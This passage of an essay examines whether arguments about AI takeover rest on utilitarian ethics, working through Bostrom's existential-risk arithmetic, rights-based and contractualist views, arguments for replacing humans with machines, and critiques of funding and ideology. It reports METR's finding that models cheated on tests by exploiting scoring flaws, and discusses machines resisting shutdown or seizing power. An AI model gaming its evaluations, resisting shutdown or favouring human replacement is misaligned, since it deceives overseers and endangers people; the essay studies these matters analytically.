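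More capable systems have still misbehaved while carrying out tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, reported in June 2025 that recent models sometimes cheated on its tests, for example by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When asked, the models could recognize that this was not what the user wanted. Müller and Cannon had wondered whether moral insight was possible without moral motivation. These models came close to showing that it is, at least if recognizing that the user did not want them to cheat counts as moral insight.

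This is evidence that understanding alone will not keep a system from exploiting a badly specified goal, and the problem is not limited to the very simple systems in the older examples. But these models gained no power over people by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR's findings are more relevant to badly specified goals than to instrumental convergence.

It is also unclear whether any of these models was a maximizer. A model that had learned in training to get past obstacles to a high score might cheat out of something like habit, without ranking possible futures at all. The models cheated only sometimes. They may have missed their other chances, but if they saw them and held back, that would need explaining, since an agent with a single overriding goal should have taken a good opportunity to advance it. A maximizer with an open-ended goal would also keep going after its task was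 over, but we can't learn whether these models would have from a test that ends with the task.

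## How bad a takeover would be, and on which moral views

Someone who correctly predicts that a machine with an open-ended goal will take control of the world from us must still judge how bad that would be and how much we should give up to make it less likely. Utilitarian reasoning has its greatest influence on these two judgments. It leads people to judge a takeover as much worse, and to accept much larger sacrifices to reduce the risk, than most would otherwise.

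### The cost of empty space

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the energy of stars that shine on nobody. An advanced civilization could use it to support people. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10^13. He then took an estimate that advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations per second from one star, and another that a human brain performs about 10^17. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then

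$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives. A century contains about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29. His other estimate, for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion lives a second.

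This seems to be a reason to hurry, but Bostrom thinks utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the good we could do in space were spread evenly over a billion years, one percentage point of it would be worth

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ years} = 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should accept a 10-million-year delay in colonizing space to make it one percentage point more likely that we colonize it at all. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

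According to Crary, Elon Musk linked to this paper in 2022 and called it "likely the most important paper ever written". She accurately describes it as a utilitarian case, but Bostrom makes no claim in it about what goals machines would have, and his calculations would be the same if the main danger were something else, such as a comet.

He argues that people who aren't utilitarians can reach the same conclusion. It still follows if a good life includes friendship, noble character and an appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. It requires only that a person's good doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many other people are doing well, and even these conditions can be relaxed somewhat. So a prioritarian, who also adds people's lives together, would be in much the same position as a utilitarian.

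Bostrom then considers a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are to people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. On this view nobody loses anything by never being born, and extinction is bad because it shortens lives. If it took an average of 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive, the loss would be 240 billion years of life. He puts this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and says that someone with this view should treat extinction as a very important concern but not an overriding one.

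### Eighty lives or a hundred million

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gave the calculation that critics quote most often. Suppose that the earth stays habitable for another billion years, and that a billion people live on it at any time, for a century each. The number of future lives is then

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16}$$

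Now suppose we can reduce the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. Multiplying the two gives 10^8, or 100 million lives. This agrees with Bostrom's claim, quoted in Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that such a reduction is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

The multiplication goes less well for his larger estimate, which allows for space travel and simulated minds. That estimate is 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. Bostrom gives it only a 1 percent chance of being right, and considers reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. The expected gain is

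$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30} \text{ lives}$$

Bostrom wrote that the reduction was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His own figures give a value ten billion times larger. His conclusion is the same either way, which is a reason to be uneasy about the method, since few practical questions have the same answer after an error of that size.

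Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Lives saved, counting people now alive | Lives saved, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| A tenth of a percentage point | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| A millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

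Suppose a policy would cause a million deaths and reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The expected number of lives saved would be 100 million if we count future people, but only 80 if we count just the living. Crary objects to this kind of trade, as do Loi and colleagues, and the case for it does depend on counting future people. If the same policy cut the risk by a whole percentage point, it would save far more lives than it took even if we counted only the living.

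A net saving of lives justifies the policy only if we also assume consequentialism. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill a million people to save 80 million can accept every figure in the table and still reject the policy.

The difference matters a great deal for the most notorious question in this debate, which is whether to risk nuclear war to prevent AGI. On the estimate that Torres cites in Truthdig, a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 5 billion people. Suppose the war would certainly prevent AGI, that AGI would otherwise kill everyone with probability *p*, and that the survivors of a war would recover. If we count only people now alive, the war costs fewer lives when

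$$8p > 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.625$$

If we count 10^16 future people, it results in fewer lives lost whenever *p* is above about one in two million. Yudkowsky is so pessimistic that he could perhaps defend his position with the first calculation. But the reason he gave, that humanity could still reach the stars, relies on the second calculation, and almost anyone less pessimistic would need the second to defend the same position.

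### What a government should spend

Most proposals to reduce the risk from AI are much milder than nuclear war, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show how far the interests of living people can support them. They are sympathetic to longtermism but think its best-known argument "overshoots". If the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, as the argument holds, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minute reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to work on something less dangerous, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization, cutting pensions, medical care and parks to fund this. Voters would not accept these policies, so Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use the argument.

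They replace it with the kind of analysis that governments already use for road safety. From published estimates by Toby Ord, they take a 10 percent chance over the next century of a catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

or about 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. After allowing for people who will die of other things first, they put an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. A rational egoist has reason to care about that.

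They then suppose that a set of measures costing $400 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values each life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay to make themselves slightly safer. With the lowest figure, and a steep discount because the benefit comes later, the measures are worth

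$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7 \text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

About four-fifths of this goes to Americans already alive, so the measures would pay for themselves even if later generations counted for nothing.

Most of the cost is for pandemic measures, and no more than $10 billion is for work on AI safety and governance. By the same cautious method, that $10 billion would be well spent if it reduced the chance of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10,000 over the century, spread evenly, it is 1 in 100,000 for the decade, and the spending would fail the test even if it eliminated the risk. The result therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, as it should. If the calculation included 10^16 future people, the spending would pass in either case.

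Cost-benefit analysis also adds up benefits across people, so a critic might call it utilitarian. But it measures benefits by willingness to pay, which gives a rich person's safety more weight than a poor person's, and Shulman and Thornley's main estimate leaves out benefits to foreigners. A utilitarian would reject both features. Shulman and Thornley do mention benefits to other countries as an extra reason for the spending.

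### Reasons that don't come from a sum

Other moral traditions have their own reasons to fear a takeover, which don't involve comparing totals.

A defender of rights can object both to what the machine would do to people and to the risk its builders have already imposed on them. Nozick, who opposed utilitarianism, began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by saying that individuals have rights, and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". Killing them for their atoms is surely one of these things. He also saw that risk is a problem for such a view, since almost everything we do might injure someone, and a ban on every risk would stop us from driving. So a defender of rights has to say how large a risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. A ten percent risk would be too large on any plausible answer.

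Rights can also explain why losing control to an AI would be bad even if nobody died. Suppose an AI took over and looked after us so well that everyone's welfare rose from 10 to 12. A utilitarian would have to call this an improvement. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant imagined a benevolent government that treated its subjects as children who couldn't tell what was good for them. He called it the greatest despotism conceivable because it took away their freedom, an objection that holds even if the subjects are comfortable.

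Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, 2017) applies this view to the end of humanity. On this view, people who never come into existence have no complaint, because they are not around to object. People who would suffer pain, die early, live in dread or see their projects lose their point do have one. Contractualists consider complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up, so the wrong doesn't become overwhelming because there are 8 billion victims, though each victim's complaint is about as serious as a complaint can be.

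In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two Vatican departments discuss weapons that can choose their own targets. They report that some AI researchers consider such technology an existential risk to humanity, and they say this danger demands serious attention. They base human dignity on our creation in the image of God. Someone who accepts this doesn't need to estimate how many people could live in the future to think that a machine should not dispose of us.

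Thorstad cites Jan Narveson, Johann Frick and David Benatar when listing ways to deny that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people". Frick agrees that we have no reason to create people merely because they would be happy, and Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Any of them could reject the sum with 10^16 lives in it, but none has to be unconcerned about a machine that kills everyone. Benatar thinks it would be much worse for humanity to die out because something kills people than because people stop having children. Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable in itself, so we have reason to sustain it, much as we might have reason to preserve a language or a species without wanting as many speakers or animals as possible.

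### Tiny probabilities

Torres's sneeze objection works well against Bostrom's 2013 calculation but poorly against the one that counts only living people.

The probabilities in that calculation aren't tiny. Shulman and Thornley report that Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI at more than 10 percent by 2070, and that the median answer in a survey of machine learning researchers was 5 percent for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Ord gets 10 percent by multiplying a one in two chance of human-level AI within the century by a one in five chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong. These are all guesses, and Shulman and Thornley admit that researchers' answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording. But even if the 5 percent guess is fifty times too high, there is still a one in a thousand chance that everybody dies or loses all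 say in their future. People in the United States wear seat belts to protect against a yearly risk of dying on the road of about one in 8,000.

The stakes are also limited for someone who counts only the people now alive, because she can't lose more than 8 billion lives. Pascal's mugger succeeds because he can always threaten more people. If you doubt him a million times more, he multiplies his victims by a billion. He can't keep doing that with her, so if his threat has a one in 10^20 chance of being genuine, she has almost no reason to pay him five dollars.

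The size of the risk is also different from how much one person can reduce it. A donor might think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that her $100 will lower that probability by one in a trillion. If she counts only living people, her donation saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation, which is still better than many things she could do with $100. But if the true reduction is one in a quadrillion, her donation does almost nothing on that view. If she also counts 10^16 future people, even the lower figure means ten lives saved in expectation, so hardly any doubt about how much she can help would stop her from giving.

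Thorstad's series on the mathematics of existential risk is about ways in which such estimates become inflated, and one of them concerns the dangers that come later. To get 10^16 lives, humanity has to last for ten million centuries. Suppose instead that every century has a 10 percent chance of being the last. If we survive this one, the expected number of further centuries is

$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \cdots = 9$$

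With a billion people in each century, that is 9 billion future lives, and cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 90 of them in expectation. This is close to the 80 we get by counting only people alive today. So anyone who uses the enormous figure has to believe that the danger is high now, will soon fall to almost nothing, and will stay there for a billion years. Some longtermists do believe this, partly because they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect us. This is a bold prediction that doesn't follow from the moral theory.

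### When the living would rather hurry

Counting only living people can make a utilitarian less cautious. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom pointed out that some people now alive might live to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology if it came soon enough to stop them from ageing. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against that of dying of old age before the technology arrives, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

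Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out in detail. He compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being that 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that an average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live for some 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

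$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } x < 0.97$$

If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to one in three. Bostrom gets this limit by comparing a launch today with never launching. He also considers waiting while researchers make the machine safer, and in most of his cases the best delay is a few years at most.

Suppose that waiting 50 years to launch would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, that reduction would justify a delay of up to 100 million years, so a total utilitarian would wait. But in Bostrom's model an average living person has a one in forty chance of dying each year, and so less than a 30 percent chance of surviving the 50 years. Her life expectancy is about 1,120 years if the launch happens today and about 390 if it happens after the delay. Leaving future people out therefore favours launching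 today in this example, although critics of longtermism often suggest that counting them makes technologists reckless.

Giving priority to the worse off further strengthens the case for speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he reruns the model so that each extra year counts for less than the one before, the best delays get longer. He also says that he is examining one perspective among several, and he leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, for later work.

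Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and one needn't be a longtermist to agree. Life expectancy is an average, so it leaves out preferences such as that of a grandmother who would happily give up her own chance of living 1,400 years to be sure her grandchildren reach 70. It also treats humanity as a single patient, but real patients consent to treatment, and nobody has proposed asking 8 billion people for their consent.

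### Replacement by happier machines

Utilitarians also have a reason to welcome some takeovers. Suppose the earth can support 8 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, or 800 billion conscious machines with a welfare of 20 each, but not both. The totals, in billions, are

$$8 \times 10 = 80 \qquad\qquad 800 \times 20 = 16{,}000$$

A utilitarian who counts a machine's welfare equally with a person's should prefer that the machines replace humanity. Killing everyone to make room for them would be terrible, but the loss would be at most 80 and the gain would be 16,000. Even if she is only 1 percent sure that the machines feel anything, the expected gain is 160, which is still larger than the loss. The worry about gambling on tiny probabilities to save humanity therefore also applies to gambling on them to replace it.

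Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the case from a milder premise than utilitarianism. It argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Shiller thinks we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we like, including a great capacity to live well, and concludes that we should arrange our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. Many people who would never add up welfare think we should leave our descendants a better world if it takes little sacrifice, and Shiller questions whether those descendants must be human.

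The condition about cost is important because a generation that chooses to have no children gives up something, but nobody kills it, whereas the machine in the risk argument takes the planet from people who are using it. We also have no reason to expect that machine to build a happy civilization, so Shiller and Bostrom could agree that a world of paperclips would be a disaster.

People who aren't utilitarians have welcomed succession too. Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook that Roff quotes, argued in a 2023 talk that we should prepare for AI to succeed us and not resist it. He seems to have been moved more by admiration for greater minds than by the total pleasure they would feel. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or a drastic curtailment of its potential, and a machine that replaced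 us would also fit that description. Under this definition, whether the takeover was a catastrophe would depend on what the machine did with the universe afterwards.

The simplest reply is the person-affecting view that machines that don't yet exist have no claim on us to create them. Bernard Williams gave a different reply in *The Human Prejudice*, where he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after a fair inquiry, that the universe would be better without us. He thought that anyone ready to help them had forgotten whose side he was on. In his view, loyalty to humanity needed no further justification because we have no standpoint outside human life from which to ask for one. Williams knew that people have said similar things on behalf of their nation or race, but he thought that race had never been a good reason for treating someone differently, while being human matters to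 how we think about one another.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom also consider a compromise with beings that could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than we do. They compare giving such beings everything with giving them 99.99 percent and leaving 0.01 percent to humans. The second option achieves almost all the good a utilitarian could want, and in a rich enough future the human share could still be larger than everything we have now. A strict utilitarian would reject it, because the machines would also produce more welfare with the last 0.01 percent, but most people drawn to utilitarianism are less strict.

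A utilitarian who favours replacing humans with machines still has reason to oppose doing it carelessly. By the same calculation that made one percentage point of safety worth a delay of 10 million years, she should wait a very long time to be sure that the machines are conscious and happy. If they turned out to feel nothing, replacement would have reduced welfare from 80 to zero.

### "Make us happy"

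Writers on AI risk often illustrate failure with a machine that pursues human welfare. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the goal its programmers gave it in a way they never intended. If the goal is to make us smile, the machine might paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers change the goal to making us happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

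In Russell's story about the cure for cancer, another such example, a machine gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials, and a utilitarian would probably condemn that machine too. Russell says that someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, which comes to about 9 million people a year. Bringing the cure forward by five years would save about 45 million lives, but if one in a hundred of the people with new tumours died before it arrived, the trials would kill 80 million. The machine's goal sounded like welfare but left out most of what makes people's lives go well or badly.

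The utilitarian's verdict may change with the figures, though, whereas a defender of rights would not need to know the death rate. If only one in a thousand died, the trials would kill 8 million people and save 45 million, and the utilitarian would have to ask whether the suffering of everyone else outweighed the net saving of 37 million lives.

The smiling faces are also an easy case, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. The electrodes are harder, since the people who have them feel intense pleasure, and a hedonistic utilitarian can't deny that this is good for them. Bostrom can present the electrodes as a failure only because he expects readers to want more from life than pleasure.

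## What the authors' own ethics would show

Readers of *Astronomical Waste* often take Bostrom for a utilitarian. A critic might conclude that the instrumental convergence argument must be utilitarian because utilitarians invented it. To judge this claim, we need to know what the people who developed the argument believe and how much their beliefs could tell us about it.

### What they say about themselves

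In a 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, host Spencer Greenberg told Bostrom that people sometimes describe him as a utilitarian, though Greenberg didn't think Bostrom identified as one. Bostrom replied, "I don't have a good label", and said that he finds all such -isms confining.

He then described the moral parliament, a way of deciding what to do when you don't know which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009) had presented the idea in a post about joint work with Toby Ord, warning that it was only "a kind of metaphor". Suppose you give utilitarianism a 40 percent chance of being right, an ethics of duties 35 percent, and an ethics of good character 25 percent. If you always followed the most likely theory, you would act as a utilitarian. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the utilitarians have 40 seats and need 11 more votes for a majority, so they have to bargain.

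Bostrom thinks this makes a person wiser and less prone to fanaticism. He also says that delegates for a less probable theory may get their way on a matter they care about intensely, in return for concessions elsewhere. Delegates who count 10^16 future lives will care intensely about extinction, and they could concede almost everything else to get their way on it. So someone can decline the utilitarian label and still put existential risk first largely for utilitarian reasons.

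*Nick Bostrom an introduction* (2021), a sympathetic guide for newcomers, calls it a "common misconception" that Bostrom is a hardcore utilitarian. It describes him as a pluralist who finds utilitarianism one useful framework among many. This account is second-hand, but it fits what he said in the interview.

Yudkowsky is closer to utilitarianism in some ways. In his thought experiment about torture and dust specks (Torres told it with eyelashes), he defended choosing the torture, which commits him to adding up small harms. But in a 2007 essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalled telling a futurist that he wouldn't take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, because he wanted to make the discovery himself. Though he is a consequentialist, he argued a year later that people should keep to rules such as the one against killing even when they calculate that breaking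 them would do more good, because they are so prone to calculations that favour themselves.

Russell comes closest to defending a utilitarian theory in print, when he asks how a machine should treat many people with conflicting preferences. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks and now warn about AI, don't seem to have endorsed a moral theory. Hinton usually argues that a machine free to set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with nearly all of them. Bengio has said in talks that he changed his mind when he wondered whether his young grandson would have a life in twenty years, a concern he could have whether or not he was a utilitarian.

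### What the surveys found

Nobody seems to have asked the people who wrote the AI risk arguments which moral theory they hold, and there may be too few of them for percentages to mean much. The closest thing is a pair of surveys by AE Studio, a technology company, which reached about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. But most people who work on alignment have never published a general case for fearing AI. There are better figures on moral theory for the communities in which several of the authors write.

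In the table, deontology is the view that duties can require or forbid an act regardless of its results, and virtue ethics is the view that good character comes first.

| Who answered | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | Deontology | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 21% | 25% | 20% | 34% |
| Effective altruists, 2015 | 69% | 5% | 3% | 22% |
| LessWrong readers, 2022 | 62% | 14% | 6% | 18% |

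The philosophers' figures come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The 1,741 people who answered the question could choose several theories, but the table counts only those who chose one. If we include those who chose several, 31 percent of philosophers accept or lean toward consequentialism. *EA Survey 2017 Series Community Demographics* gives the figures for effective altruists and reports that the 2017 answers were very similar. It also separates the 56 percent who called themselves utilitarians from the 13 percent who were other kinds of consequentialist. The LessWrong figures come from *2022 Survey Results* and cover 180 people. The share of consequentialists was the same in 2024, when 267 people answered.

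So consequentialism is at least twice as common in these communities as among philosophers. The critics are right that there is a connection, although the respondents chose to take part and may not be typical.

But the label is only a loose guide to what someone would do. PhilPeople also asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you push a man off a footbridge into its path. About 530 philosophers accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, but only about 380 respondents would push. Even if all 380 were consequentialists, and so was everyone who skipped the question, at least a hundred consequentialists did not choose to push. Brennan cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Brennan adds that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act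 on some of theirs, so their theories may influence their behavior more.

One unflattering explanation of the overlap between consequentialism and the fear of AI is that people took both views from Yudkowsky. LessWrong grew up around his writing, and in the same few years he argued both for adding up harms and for fearing AI. If a thousand readers took both views from him, their agreement adds very little to the evidence in his essays, though he may still have been right.

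### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is to conclude that a claim is true or false merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about chemistry, but chemists accept the ring structure because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory. That evidence doesn't depend on how Kekulé got the idea.

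The origin of a belief can also be a reason to give it up. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you find out that someone slipped you this pill, you learn that your belief doesn't depend on who won. You should then give it up until you have looked at a history book, even though you haven't learned that it is false. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

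A person might fear AI only because everyone at his weekly meetup does, and he might have come to fear vaccines just as readily at a different meetup. He should then set his fear aside and look at the premises. This is easy for part of the risk argument, since anyone can see why a robot that values only chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, whoever first pointed it out. It is much harder for the premise that aligned machines will be difficult to build, or for an estimate that the danger is 10 percent. These depend on judgement, and we often accept them because we trust the people who make them, so it matters a lot how those people came by their views.

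Funding can mislead us even if every researcher is honest. Suppose you think there is a one in five chance that AI is dangerous. You ask one research team to look into it. The team will find a persuasive argument for danger with probability 0.8 if the danger is real, and with probability 0.2 if it isn't. If the team comes back with such an argument, the chance that the danger is real rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

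Now suppose instead that a rich donor pays twenty teams and publicizes any persuasive argument for danger that they find. If there is no danger, the probability that at least one team finds an argument anyway is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

You were almost certain to hear a persuasive argument whether or not the danger was real, so hearing one should leave your estimate at about 20 percent. (The figures are illustrative and assume that the teams work independently.) You can improve that estimate by checking the argument yourself. But an argument that has survived this selection may have a flaw that is hard to see, which is a reason to check it for longer.

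A concept can also carry a value judgement from the person who introduced it, without later users noticing. "Existential risk" is a good example. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the concept has a value component as well as a descriptive one, and that the value component is especially prominent in the case of AI. Whether a universe of paperclips would waste most of our potential depends on what we think that potential is.

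Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, find the same problem with the words "safety" and "misalignment". Using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it wrongly singles out. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism when it describes a program that has put someone out of work. The risk argument doesn't need these words, because its conclusion that a machine would seek power over people means the same thing if we never call this an existential risk or a failure of safety.

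### Three ways to criticize an ideology

The critics usually speak of ideology. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished criticizing an ideology for its falsehood, for its function, and for its origin. Each of these criticisms requires proving something different.

| Criticism | Applied to the risk argument | What the critic has to prove |
|---|---|---|
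| Falsehood | A premise is mistaken, or presents a value judgement as a fact | That the premise is mistaken, or that the argument needs the hidden judgement |
| Function | The argument helps AI companies gain money and power | That it has this effect, and that the effect is bad |
| Origin | People believe the argument because of motives they would not admit to | That these motives sustain the belief, and that people would drop it if they recognized them |

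Torres's doubts about robot mosquitoes concern whether a claim is true, so the relevant evidence is about technology. Crary's phrase "ideological cover" describes the function a belief serves, and a belief can be useful to the powerful and also be true. For example, toothpaste companies profit from the true belief that sugar rots teeth.

The account of TESCREAL's roots in eugenics is a criticism of where the beliefs came from. Geuss saw that a criticism of this kind might seem to commit the genetic fallacy. It avoids the fallacy if people hold the belief only because they don't know why they hold it. A programmer might, for example, fear AI mainly because the fear makes programmers the most important people alive, and lose interest if he noticed this. There are probably some people like him, but it is hard to see Hinton as one of them, since he told *The New York Times* in 2023 that a part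 of him regretted his life's work. And Julian Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society is no reason to change one's mind about whether a chess robot would resist being switched off.

### A test with real people

If the instrumental convergence argument depends on utilitarian premises, nobody who rejects utilitarianism can consistently accept it. A single person who rejects utilitarianism and accepts the argument without contradiction is enough to show that it doesn't. Consistency matters because a deontologist who fears AI might have failed to notice a utilitarian premise.

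Bostrom's own ethics are a poor test of whether the arguments presuppose utilitarianism, because he gives it some weight in his parliamentary model of moral uncertainty. Yudkowsky is a better test of whether the arguments presuppose that only happiness matters, because he rejects that claim. He does accept that outcomes are what count. Brennan mentions people who are "bought in on AI risk" but reject the Repugnant Conclusion. They can't be total utilitarians, though they might accept another version of utilitarianism.

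Catholic teaching gives a clearer case. In his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*, Pope John Paul II rejected consequentialism by name and held that some acts are always wrong, whatever good they might lead to. *Antiqua et Nova*, written by Vatican departments that share that teaching, takes the existential danger from autonomous weapons seriously. In October 2025, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Other signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, who is not known as a utilitarian.

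Benanti's signature doesn't show that he accepts the risk argument, because the statement lists several worries, including the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity, and a signatory might care about only one of them. But he could accept the argument without contradicting himself. Nothing in Catholic moral teaching conflicts with Carlsmith's five predictions, and his beliefs about human dignity could lead him to accept that a takeover would be a catastrophe.

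If the argument were persuasive because of utilitarian ethics, we would expect its opponents to attack the ethics when they explain why they aren't afraid. Torres and Marc Andreessen, who agree about very little else, instead attack its claims about technology and machine psychology. Torres rejects utilitarianism, but Torres's doubts about the argument are mostly about whether a machine could kill everyone. Andreessen shares many of Yudkowsky's assumptions about the future, but he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill us a category error because he thinks a machine doesn't want anything.

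Bristow and colleagues see the same pattern in the wider dispute between people who work on AI ethics and people who work on alignment. They think one root difference is how likely each side thinks an uncontrollable AI is, and that differences in values also matter. They write that the alignment agenda "expresses mainly utilitarian values" because it aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while people in AI ethics prioritize those who bear the heaviest burdens. The part about future generations fairly describes many longtermists. But wanting to protect as many people as possible is not distinctively utilitarian, since fire brigades, for example, want that too.

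### Money and attention

The critics' best answer is that the main issue is wealthy people deciding which of many possible dangers the public hears about, not whether the argument is valid. Crary says the story of longtermism shows how money can give damaging ideas "a foothold with the public". One of her examples is the Future of Life Institute. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found it, and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $650 million in 2021. On this view, wealthy people can do this without anyone making a false claim or a bad inference.

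Bristow and colleagues describe how talk of existential risk can benefit AI companies whether or not the risk is real:

- It suggests that their products are extremely powerful, which attracts investors and staff.
- It can encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
- It draws attention away from disputes over copyright, surveillance and pay.

They conclude that academics with good intentions can end up promoting the companies' interests without meaning to.

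This criticism of function is serious, and much of it may be right. But it requires evidence that attention to one danger takes money or attention from another. People who work on alignment dispute that it does, and Bristow and colleagues list this among the questions researchers have begun to test. Brennan points out that large funders in effective altruism, such as Open Philanthropy, divide their money between charities that mainly help people alive now and charities that mainly help future people. That weakens the charge against those funders, but it doesn't show that they divide the money well.

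Utilitarian ethics may have some influence here, because a donor who counts 10^16 future people has a reason to put AI ahead of nearly everything else. But a donor who is more frightened of robots than of biased software would distort the public debate in much the same way. Crary's proposed remedy, keeping private money from distorting journalism, politics and education, would apply to both donors. She is right that money doesn't reliably indicate good ideas, but it doesn't reliably indicate bad ones either.

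Bristow and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, offer a way to keep what is valuable in work on AI safety while criticizing the ideology around it. They borrow a distinction from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Nearly everyone shares the abstract and rather vague *concept* of justice, but people disagree about *conceptions* of justice, which spell out what it requires, such as whether people should get what they deserve or what they need. Bristow and colleagues suggest that we can similarly separate the concept of AI safety from the conception that the TESCREAL critics attack, which includes a view about AGI's place in human history and about whether we should want it.

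This distinction lets a critic reject Bostrom's posthuman future without denying that a machine might be dangerous. It doesn't solve the problem of money, because a donor has to fund a particular conception, and people can easily come to treat the best-funded one as the meaning of "safety". The claim that power helps with almost any goal fits more than one conception. Someone who hopes a superintelligence will cure ageing can use this claim to argue for building the machine carefully, and someone who thinks we should never build one can use it to argue for a ban.
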